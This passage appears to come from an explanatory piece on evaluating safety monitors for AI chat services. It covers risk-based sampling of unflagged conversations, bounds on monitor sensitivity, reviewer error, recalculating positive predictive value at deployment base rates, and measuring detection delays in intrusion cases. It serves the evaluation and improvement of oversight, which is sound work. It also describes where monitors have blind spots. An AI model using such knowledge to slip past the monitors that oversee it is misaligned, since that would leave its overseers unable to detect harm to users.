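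To find more of the misses, staff can sample unflagged traffic by risk, reading more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold. In the service with 10 million conversations, suppose they read 15,000 of the riskiest 100,000 unflagged ones and 15,000 of the remainder, and find 30 harmful conversations in the first group and none in the second. Those 30 imply about 200 misses among the riskiest 100,000, so the monitor's sensitivity is 71% or less. A purely random sample of 30,000 would more likely than not have contained none of those 200.

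Even if a sample of 15,000 from the remaining 9.9 million conversations contains no harm, up to 1 in 5,000 of the remainder could be harmful conversations that the monitor missed. That would be nearly 2,000 in all, so sensitivity could be as low as 19%. Sampling by risk is a good way to show that a monitor misses something, but it provides poor evidence that the monitor misses nothing. It works better if the risk ranking comes from a source other than the monitor, such as user complaints, because a conversation that the monitor badly misjudged will be far below its threshold.

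Errors in human judgement also limit every kind of sampling. If reviewers wrongly call one harmless conversation in 1,000 harmful, they would report 30 misses in a sample of 30,000 that contained none. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's responses to people in distress as desirable or undesirable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Those conversations were difficult, and agreement on everyday ones would be much higher, but each apparent miss still needs a second opinion. Reviewing unflagged conversations also means reading the private messages of people who have raised no suspicion, which is a reason to keep the samples small.

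A PPV from a test is misleading until it is recalculated for the base rate in deployment. A monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% has a PPV of 95% on a test set in which half of the messages are harmful. At 0.05%, OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, the PPV is about 0.9%. That estimate could be wrong, but at half or double the rate the PPV is 0.4% or 1.8%, so at least 98 in 100 alerts are false at all three rates. A more serious weakness is that ordinary messages may be easier to recognise as harmless than those in the test, in which case the recalculated PPV is too low.

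Once the monitor is running, reviewers can measure PPV directly from its alerts without knowing which cases it missed. For violence, they would still have to judge whether a conversation looks dangerous, and the debate among a dozen employees over the Tumbler Ridge posts shows how hard that can be.

When there is no lead time, the developer can report the delay, preferably in stages. Six days passed between the end of the intrusion at Hugging Face and the alert that exposed it, and OpenAI took another day to recognise the connection. OpenAI blocked the test from running at all 23 days after the first alert in June. The first two figures measure how long detection took, while the third mostly measures how long people took to respond, so a faster detector would have done little to shorten it.

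Delays of this kind can be measured only for incidents that someone discovered, so the average is too short because it omits intrusions that are still unknown. Planted cases give a fairer figure, because the developer knows how many there were and can count each missed one as having the longest delay. The median is then meaningful as long as the monitor catches more than half of them.
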